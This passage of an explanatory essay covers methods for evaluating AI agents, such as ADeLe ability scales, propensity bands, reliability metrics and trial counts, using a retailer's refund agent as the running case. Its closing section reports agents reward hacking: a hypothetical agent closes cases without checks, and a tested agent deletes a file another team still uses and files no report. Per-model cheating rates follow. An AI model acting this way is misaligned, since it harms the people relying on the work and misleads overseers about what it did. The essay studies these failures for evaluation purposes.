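The alternative is to rate each task on fixed scales and then find the highest level a model can handle on each scale. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) does this with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Its scales build on the fourteen abilities that Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, had proposed earlier.

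ADeLe has 18 scales, each with a written rubric that describes the levels and gives three example questions for each. Eleven scales cover general abilities:

- attention and scanning
- verbal comprehension
- verbal expression
- learning and abstraction
- identifying relevant information
- monitoring one's own thinking
- knowing what one does not know
- modelling other minds
- logical reasoning
- quantitative reasoning
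- spatial reasoning

Five more cover knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. The last two measure what makes a task harder without requiring more of any ability. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the model is to have seen something similar in training, and "volume" reflects how long the task would take a competent person. Ten simple sums marked as a single question are high in volume but need no more quantitative reasoning than one sum. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

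A task's demand level is how much of an ability it requires, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very much). As a rule of thumb, nearly everyone can answer a question at level 1, about one person in a hundred at level 3, and one in ten thousand at level 5. In a well-known puzzle from child psychology, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this puzzle might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Level 4 seems high for a puzzle that most schoolchildren solve, which shows how rough the rule of thumb is. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes a way to recalibrate the levels against estimated success rates for the world's population.

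Zhou and colleagues took 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had the language model GPT-4o rate each question on all 18 scales, which gave 289,944 ratings. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 are usually considered good. The five raters belonged to the team that devised the method, so outsiders might agree with GPT-4o less. A better test of the ratings is whether they can predict performance.

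### From success curves to ability profiles

They then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science, and worked out how often the model succeeded at each level. Through these points they drew an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises. A simple curve of this type is

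$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - d)}}$$

where d is the demand level, k is how steeply the curve falls, and θ is the ability. When d equals θ, the model succeeds half the time, and this is how Zhou and colleagues define ability. Repeating the procedure for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

For Meta's model Llama-3.1-405B, the natural science curve gives an ability of 4.3. The model answered 62% of the questions behind that curve correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. The other 14 models don't affect its ability figure either.

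The 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, which has the same title as the *Nature* article, gives an example with four abilities. A system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0).

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Fourth ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system has | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The task demands | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

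We predict that the system will fail, because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands. Comparing the averages would suggest success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25. If the second ability were modelling other minds, the task might be to resolve a dispute in which the customer and the courier tell different stories. More knowledge or better arithmetic would not help the system with it.

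The *Nature* article instead uses a real model, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its abilities are 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on a benchmark of school mathematics, where a typical question demands 2 and 1 on those scales, and 13.3% on a benchmark of olympiad problems, where the demands are 4 and 5. Both results are unsurprising given the model's ability profile, though people could cite the first as proof that it can reason and the second as proof that it can't.

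The profiles also differ in ways that could matter to a buyer. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were stronger in logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. A vendor that replaced its large model with a cheaper, smaller one might therefore keep much of the agent's reasoning ability but lose some of its knowledge.

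### What common benchmarks measure

Researchers can use the same ratings to check whether a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for this. The questions should cover a wide range of demands on the ability that the makers say they are testing, with a mean level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They should also demand little of anything else, with a mean below 2 on every other scale.

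None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. Six did not cover a wide enough range on any scale. For the other 14, the ADeLe Team gives a validity percentage based on how closely the abilities the makers named match those the questions test. Nine score 0%, and the best, a science benchmark called SciBench, scores 40%. So only five of the 20 tested even one of the intended abilities over a wide range. One benchmark, drawn from civil service exams, was meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions varied mainly in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences they required. Another, on medical calculations, mostly tested whether a model could find the right details in a long patient record.

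The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, and some of the benchmarks would have passed under different ones. A benchmark whose questions are all easy automatically fails the first condition, even if every question is about the right thing. Still, the results are bad enough that most of the benchmarks would probably fail even if the cut-offs were changed modestly. A certificate that reported "87% on a reasoning benchmark" could be accurate but mean little, which is the second kind of misleading certificate that Cihon and colleagues describe.

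### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues next trained a performance predictor, called an assessor in the research literature, for each model. The predictor is a separate program that learns from the model's past successes and failures. It uses only a question's 18 demand levels and guessing figure, not the question itself, to estimate the probability that the model will succeed, without running the model.

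The main measure of the predictor's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15 models, the AUROC was 0.882 on new questions from tasks the predictor had trained on and 0.851 on tasks it had never seen. The averages over all 15 models were 0.84 and 0.81. When the researchers held back entire benchmarks from training, the average fell to 0.75.

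They compared the predictor based on demand levels with a language model they had trained to predict success from the full text of the questions. The language model did about as well on familiar tasks, slightly worse on unseen tasks (0.79), and much worse on unseen benchmarks. The demand-based predictor was also well calibrated: its predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. It took about four seconds to train on a laptop processor, while the language model took some 300 hours on a graphics processor.

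*ADeLe*, a summary on Microsoft's website, describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This seems to be mistaken, because the 0.882 is for familiar tasks and an AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a predictor that always forecasts success is 99% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it never predicts a failure.

How useful would such a predictor be to the retailer? Take the bad agent from the earlier example, which fails on 8% of requests and would lose the retailer 43,200 euros a month. Suppose the retailer uses a predictor to send the riskiest requests to its clerks, and sets the threshold so that they receive 80% of the cases the agent would get wrong. (The figures assume that the risk scores of good and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the clerks handle their share as they do now.)

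| Predictor | Requests sent to clerks | Agent's failure rate on the rest | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8% | −43,200 euros |
| AUROC of 0.75 | about 4,800 | 3.1% | about 4,000 euros |
| AUROC of 0.85 | about 3,100 | 2.3% | about 11,000 euros |

Even a mediocre predictor turns the loss into a small gain, though the clerks would still do nearly half the work. This supports Hernández-Orallo's view that it matters a lot whether people can anticipate a system's errors. The lower figure is the safer estimate for refunds because they resemble none of the 20 benchmarks. Nobody has tested the method on refund requests, so the real figure could be even lower.

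### Newer models and agents

The models in the *Nature* study are about two years old, and the newest from OpenAI is a December 2024 version of o1. The best of them already had some abilities above 5, beyond the top of the scale, and the researchers could only estimate these by extending the curve. The study also had very few questions at level 5 or above. Current models are much stronger, so the first version of ADeLe may not distinguish between them on many scales. Zhou and colleagues say the scales will need higher levels, and the ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help write new versions.

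A bigger gap is the testing of agents, since the questions are all text and each has one right answer that a program can check. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) extends the approach to agents at work. Its method rates the demands of existing benchmark questions and estimates each agent's abilities from its results. Experts in a field judge how important each ability is for a given task, and the method combines their judgments with the ability estimates to score how well the agent suits the task.

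This would be fairly easy for the retailer to use, since an experienced clerk could supply the expert judgement. But the score reflects how well the agent's strengths match the abilities that matter most, not whether the agent reaches the level the task demands. Depending on the weights, three strong abilities could offset a fourth that is too weak for the task, which is the error to avoid in the example with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2).

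### Rival descriptions of ability

ADeLe has several competitors, and the ADeLe Team has published its reasons for preferring its own method. In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, released AI capability indicators. Experts assign the levels by judgement instead of calculating them from test results. The team concedes that this is simpler and may suit policymakers, but thinks that a list of abilities needs testing against what models get right. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, borrows its list of abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and turns the results into a percentage. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026 has a different list, which the team considers better grounded. The team objects that both lack general scales on which to place tasks and systems together, so nobody can subtract a task's demand from a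 system's ability as in the example above.

Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test takers at the same time. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale shifts whenever the set of models or benchmarks changes, and that one number is not enough to explain why a model fails at a particular task.

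The case for a single index is stronger than this suggests. If one factor accounts for 75% of the differences between models, a single number will usually be enough to rank them, and a retailer choosing between two agents may want little more. But after the purchase, the index can't help the retailer decide which requests to give the agent, because it is the same for every request.

Item response theory can also be more detailed than Epoch's index. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a version with 35 mathematical abilities to profile 41 models, and could then predict the models' results on questions they had not yet faced. Zhou and colleagues had written that most such methods can't do this. However, the work covers only mathematics, and somebody had to specify which abilities each question involves, much as ADeLe's rubrics do. The two approaches may turn out to be more similar than their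 supporters suggest. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities matters less than checking the list against real results.

### Propensities

An agent may be able to do a task and still get it wrong because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but favours one gender. Its mistakes come from this propensity, and no test of its planning ability would reveal them.

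Propensities need a different kind of curve. More ability never hurts, but both too much and too little of a propensity can. Suppose an agent may choose between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. These are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average, so the middle option is best. A very cautious agent takes the 10 dollars and a reckless one goes for the 500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower and an upper limit, with an "ideal band" between them:

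$$P(\text{success}) = A \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta - b_l)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u - \theta)}}$$

Here θ is the system's propensity, bₗ and bᵤ are the limits, a sets how sharply success falls near them, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. At either limit, the system succeeds about half the time. If the upper limit is infinite, the last fraction becomes 1 and the formula turns into the ordinary curve for ability.

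The width of the band depends on the stakes. For example, a system that prefers red things to blue ones might have to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, even a slight preference for red can lead to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds 200, it would take a much stronger preference.

The researchers tested four propensities: this colour preference, attitude to risk, extraversion, and the tendency to make claims about things one doesn't know. They wrote easy multiple-choice questions, so that wrong answers would seldom be due to lack of ability, and pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other. A propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and predictions based on both abilities and propensities were better than those based on either alone. This is good evidence that the method can detect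 a strong, deliberately induced tendency, but weaker evidence that it can detect the milder tendencies of an ordinary agent, which a certifier would have to measure.

For refunds, the relevant propensity might be suspicion. An agent with too little suspicion pays dishonest claims, and one with too much refuses honest customers. The ideal range is probably narrower for an expensive camera than for a pair of socks, because either mistake costs little with socks. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose a broader profile that would include suggestibility, meaning how easily a user can talk the system into something. They point out that a model can learn to say "I may be wrong" without becoming any better calibrated. The proposal comes from a company, and the profile still needs trials.

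Any such measurement assumes that the tendency is stable. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) points out that if a model's choices change when someone repeats or slightly rewords the question, the benchmark cannot predict the model's behaviour even within the test.

### What a certified ability profile would tell the retailer

A certified profile would let the retailer compare agents from different vendors on the same scales. The retailer could also have a language model rate last month's requests using the public rubrics, to see which ones come close to each agent's limits. It would also learn something about why an agent fails, which matters because an agent that is poor at modelling other minds needs different treatment from one that loses track of details in long order histories.

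But the profile would not contain the failure rate that the retailer needs. An agent's ability is the demand level at which it fails half the time, and the refund agent must be right in at least 96% of cases to be worth using. How far below its ability it must work to reach that rate depends on the steepness of its curve. Suppose two agents both have a certified ability of 4.3 in logical reasoning, and only the logic makes the requests difficult. At demand level 2, an agent with a steepness of 1.5 would fail about 3% of the time and earn the retailer 80 cents per decision. An agent with a steepness of 1 would fail 9% of the time and lose the retailer 5.48 euros per decision. (The steepness values are invented, but Zhou and colleagues did find some curves much flatter than others.) A certificate would therefore be more useful if it gave the success rate at each demand level and the number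 of questions each rate is based on.

The retailer should also be careful with the curve's predictions for easy tasks. According to the formula, with a steepness of 1.5, an agent with an ability of 7 would fail at level 3 only about once in 400 tries. If it still got 1% of refunds at that level wrong, most of its errors would have to come from something other than a lack of ability, such as a missing courier record or a habit of skipping checks. As models improve, a growing share of errors in routine work will probably have such causes, and ability profiles will explain fewer of them.

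The test does not cover some of the retailer's hardest cases. The first version of ADeLe has no images, so it cannot cover the blurred photograph. Zhou and colleagues also left out tasks with several valid answers and questions that seemed subjective or ambiguous. Those exclusions were sensible for building a scale, but many disputes between a customer and a courier are ambiguous, and staff following the same policy might decide them differently. In addition, the profile would describe the underlying language model rather than the agent the retailer is buying, which has access to a mailbox and a payment system.

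A vendor might also train its model on the published questions. ADeLe's atypicality scale can flag material that a model has probably seen before, but it can't show what a vendor did in private. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend generating new scenarios instead of using a fixed list. A certifier could write new questions and rate them with the same rubrics.

For the requests it already receives, the retailer would learn more from a trial on 100 of its own cases than from any profile. The profile is more useful for new work with no past cases, such as warranty claims on a new line of appliances. The retailer could write a few dozen sample claims and have their demands rated. If the demands came within a level or two of the agent's abilities, clerks should decide the first claims themselves and compare their decisions with the agent's.

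## Tests of reliability: repeated runs, disturbances and rare failures

The retailer can learn from an ability profile roughly how hard a refund case can get before the agent starts to fail, but not whether the agent would decide the same case the same way tomorrow, or what it would do if the order database stopped responding. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have tested for such things for decades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts the engineers' approach to AI agents.

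### Four concerns from safety engineering

The Princeton group looked at how engineers judge dependability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and railways, and found the same four concerns under different names. Consistency means doing the same thing under the same conditions, as American regulators require of flight-critical software. Robustness means coping with disturbances, which is why aviation sensors have to work in turbulence and extreme temperatures. Predictability means failing in ways that people expect, so nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures in advance. Safety, in Rabanser and colleagues' narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm. American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

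The study does not cover deliberate attacks or whether an agent has good values. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a later review, also considers whether people can govern agents that keep a memory or act on the outside world, and whether people can recover from those agents' failures.

Rabanser and colleagues turn the four concerns into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What the tester compares |
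|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of a task |
| | Types of action | The mix of actions on each run |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions on each run |
| | Resources | The cost and time of each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy before and after changes in data formats and tools |
| | Wording | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions |
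| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the share of successes |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and confidence in failures |
| | Brier score | Stated confidence and the result of each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the breaches are |

### How the scores work

To measure outcome consistency, the tester runs each of T tasks several times and notes the share of runs that succeed: q₁ for the first task, q₂ for the second, and so on. The score is an average over the tasks:

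$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2q_1-1)^2 + (2q_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2q_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task on which the agent succeeds in 80% of runs contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 to its consistency score. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Two agents can both be right 60% of the time but differ in consistency. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in 60% of its runs on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. Clerks can plan around the first agent's failures but not the second's. With only five runs per task, chance inflates the score somewhat, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

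For fault robustness, the tester makes some of the agent's tools fail on purpose and compares the accuracy under these faults with the normal accuracy:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

The scores for reworded instructions and changed formats have the same form. When an agent is very accurate, a high ratio can hide a large increase in failures. If the retailer's good agent is normally right 99% of the time and has a fault robustness of 0.97, it is right about 96% of the time when tools fail. Its failure rate therefore quadruples from 1% to about 4%, just above the break-even rate of 3.8%.

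Predictability depends on how confident the agent says it is. After each task, the tester asks for a confidence c between 0 and 1 and compares it with the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The Brier score usually measures error, but Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \frac{(c_1-y_1)^2 + (c_2-y_2)^2 + \dots + (c_T-y_T)^2}{T}$$

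An agent that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which cases to check. An equally accurate agent that states 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong is less well calibrated but far more useful. Their Brier scores, on a scale where higher is better, are 0.79 and 0.97, so the measure ranks them sensibly. It works less well for very accurate agents. One that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence scores 0.99, although its confidence would never help anyone find an error.

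Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the breaches are:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity given a violation})$$

A language model reads the record of each task, looks for breaches such as skipping an identity check, and rates the worst one 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits minor breaches in 8% of tasks therefore scores 0.98, and so does one that commits grave breaches in 2%. Few retailers would regard these agents as equally safe. Real losses also differ by much more than the factor of four between the lowest and highest ratings. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, it is common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic.

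Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They leave out safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. But their safety score is also an average, so that agent would score 0.99. A certificate should probably list each serious breach separately.

### What 15 models did

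The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings and issue refunds, so it is fairly close to the retailer's case. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

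Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the testers set the "temperature" to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Some variation still remains, for example because server load affects the calculations. The testers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways and changed the format of the data. In a separate round, they made tools fail with a probability of 0.2.

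Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The newer models were nevertheless substantially more accurate.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

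An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A vendor that reports the best of five tries therefore overstates the agent's reliability for a customer with a single refund request, whose chance of success is 80%.

Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, though the tests covered only some of the changes that agents face in practice. Merely rewording the instructions made many agents perform worse, and the newest models were only modestly better. An agent might therefore handle a database failure but respond differently to "I want my money back" and "please refund my order".

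Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. If the retailer used the agent's confidence to decide which requests go to the clerks, it would rely on discrimination, so it should test discrimination on its own requests.

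The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and most breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common breach across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the kind of error the retailer is worried about.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They used only two sets of tasks and ran each with a single "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold might give different results. The language model that judges safety can be wrong, and other researchers might reasonably choose other metrics. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, because vendors sometimes need a higher setting to get the best accuracy.

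The 26 customer-service tasks are too few to distinguish an agent that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3%, because a single task makes up nearly 4% of the test. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The study is good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the agents on sale now.

Faulty tasks like those in τ-bench can mislead certifiers too. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly all agents looked more predictable and safer on the corrected set of tasks than on the full set. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident.

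### Will better models make these tests redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so making agents more capable may not be enough to make them reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, because an agent that always succeeds is consistent and can truthfully state full confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tasks as models improve.

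I think the reply is right for difficult work but weaker for routine work. At an accuracy of a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². When accuracy is 60%, consistency can be anywhere between 0.04 and 1, so it is worth measuring. When accuracy is 99%, consistency has to be at least 0.96, so any agent good enough to handle refunds will score well on it. But high accuracy doesn't limit how much harm the failures do. The remaining 1% could be slightly late replies or large payments to fraudsters. As agents get better at routine work, certifiers will learn less from consistency scores and more from examining individual failures.

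A second objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users weight or drop metrics to suit the job. Consistency does matter for refunds, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

### How many trials a claim needs

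Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition does not yet fit AI agents, because it is unclear what counts as a failure and which tasks an agent will face. That seems true of general assistants, but the retailer has a written returns policy and a record of past requests. It can reasonably ask how many test cases it needs to show that the agent's failure rate is low enough.

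If the agent fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs so many successes in a row that an agent with a rate of p would manage them at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Claimed upper limit on the failure rate | Trials without a failure | Time at 10,000 requests a month |
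|---|---|---|
| 3.85% (break-even) | 77 | a few hours |
| 1% | 299 | about a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 25 years |

The earlier trial of 100 decisions, which allowed up to three errors, was good at distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 8%. Proving that a rate is below 1% is harder, because even 100 decisions without an error would only rule out rates above about 3%.

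The test often rejects good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 decisions deserves a certificate for "below 1%", but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would have to fail only about once in 6,000 decisions. The tester can allow for a failure by running more trials, since 473 trials with at most one failure support the 1% claim just as well. But the tester must fix the rule in advance, because a vendor that can restart the test after every failure will eventually pass.

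Passing the test once also doesn't mean that an agent is likely to pass it again. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, an agent that has just got 299 decisions right has only about an even chance of getting all of the next 299 right.

### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced cases like those in the last rows of this table long before anyone built AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers running day and night.

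*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined whether engineers could avoid needing an impractical amount of testing. One method is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. Butler and Finelli found that such models still require far too much testing. Another method is to have separate teams write several versions of a program that check each other, but this helps as much as hoped only if the versions fail independently.

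The same problem would arise if the retailer bought two agents and paid a refund only when both approved it. Suppose each agent wrongly approves 1% of requests. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve about one request in 10,000. But the errors might all fall on the same 2% of requests, such as those with blurred photographs, with each agent getting a random half of these wrong. Both would then wrongly approve 0.5% of all requests, 50 times as many. Two agents that use the same underlying model could easily share such weak spots.

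Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining different kinds of evidence allows somewhat stronger claims, but not nearly strong enough for such extreme requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industry standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

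For the retailer's everyday errors, a certifier could test for a failure rate of 1% or even 0.1% in days or weeks. But no affordable test will show that an agent causes a rare disaster, such as paying out a whole day's revenue to one account, less than once in a million decisions. The retailer would do better to make the disaster impossible, for example by having the payment system reject any refund larger than the original purchase, so that it doesn't need to know how often the agent would attempt one.

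### How errors build up over several steps

The calculation treats each refund as one trial, but the agent has to get several steps right. It might read the message, find the order, check the courier's record, look at the photograph, apply the policy and make the payment. If each step succeeds with probability s, and every error spoils the result, the chance that all n steps succeed is

$$P(\text{success}) = s^n$$

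If the agent gets each of the six steps in a refund right 99% of the time, it fails on nearly 6% of refunds and loses the retailer money. To stay below the break-even rate, it must fail less than about 0.65% of the time at each step. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes only 82% of 20-step jobs correctly.

The formula overestimates the failure rate of an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes. It can also overestimate the rate if errors cluster, because a blurred photograph that causes two errors spoils only one refund. So a certifier can't reliably calculate the failure rate of a whole job from tests of its steps. The certifier should test whole jobs, and use tests of single steps mainly to find where errors come from.

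### When 300 trials are worth 60

Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency, but they are not independent trials. Suppose a vendor runs an agent five times on each of 60 requests and reports 300 successes out of 300. If the agent always does the same thing with the same request, the vendor has really tested only 60 requests. The result rules out failure rates above 4.9%, not above 1%, so the agent might still lose the retailer money. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

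$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of runs per request, and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 1, the 300 runs give as much information as 60 independent trials, and if ρ is 0.5, they give as much as 100. The more consistent an agent is, the less information each repeated run adds. Results from different requests can be correlated too. For example, fifty complaints about one lost lorry are closer to one test case than to fifty.

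An agent's failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the agent gets 10% of disputed requests wrong and all the others right. If one request in ten is disputed, it fails 1% of the time and is worth having. If a courier strike raises the share of disputes to four in ten, it fails 4% of the time and loses the retailer 16 cents per decision, although the agent hasn't changed. This is the problem of unknown weights that Hernández-Orallo described for general assistants.

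If a certificate gave separate failure rates for disputed and undisputed requests, the retailer could recalculate the overall rate for any mix of the two. But each rate would require at least 299 trials, so a certifier that distinguished twenty kinds of request would need about 6,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that even the ranking of agents can vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

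### What an update does to the evidence

If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the 299 successes came from an agent that is no longer in use. The new model may well be better on average, but it could still be no better at refunds, or fail on different requests. A reliability growth model would help little, because it assumes that a programmer fixes faults one at a time, whereas retraining an AI model can change its behaviour everywhere at once.

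For a claim of "below 1%", the certifier could repeat the 299 trials after each update. This wouldn't work for a claim of "below 1 in 10,000" if the vendor updated the model every month, because the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests would provide only a third of the trials needed before the next version arrived. A vendor with many customers could pool its customers' results, but only if their requests were similar enough.

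Looking for differences takes less work. The vendor runs the old and new versions on the same 5,000 stored requests, and clerks examine only those on which the two versions' decisions differ. If that is 2%, the clerks have 100 cases to read. Some of the differences will be due to chance, because the same version may decide a request differently on a second run. The comparison also can't show errors that both versions make. Still, it should reveal a serious decline within a day or so.

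An agent's surroundings can change even if the model stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues describe a flight database that, after an update, returns its fields in a different order and its dates in a different format. They recommend re-running tests at regular intervals and including such changes in them. For the retailer, a new returns policy or courier is also a reason to test again.

### Agents that cheat

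All these calculations assume that the tester recognises a failure. The tester can miss one when an agent engages in reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring program without doing the job properly. For example, a refund agent whose vendor rewards it for closing cases might close a difficult one without checking the courier's record. If the tester misses half of all failures, 299 apparent successes show only that the failure rate is below 2%.

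In December 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan published results on how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which the tester asked the agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

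| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are large, even between models from the same developer, so a vendor that switched from one Google model to another could greatly change its agent's behaviour. Neighbouring models in the ranking are harder to tell apart. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some interest in staying on good terms with them.

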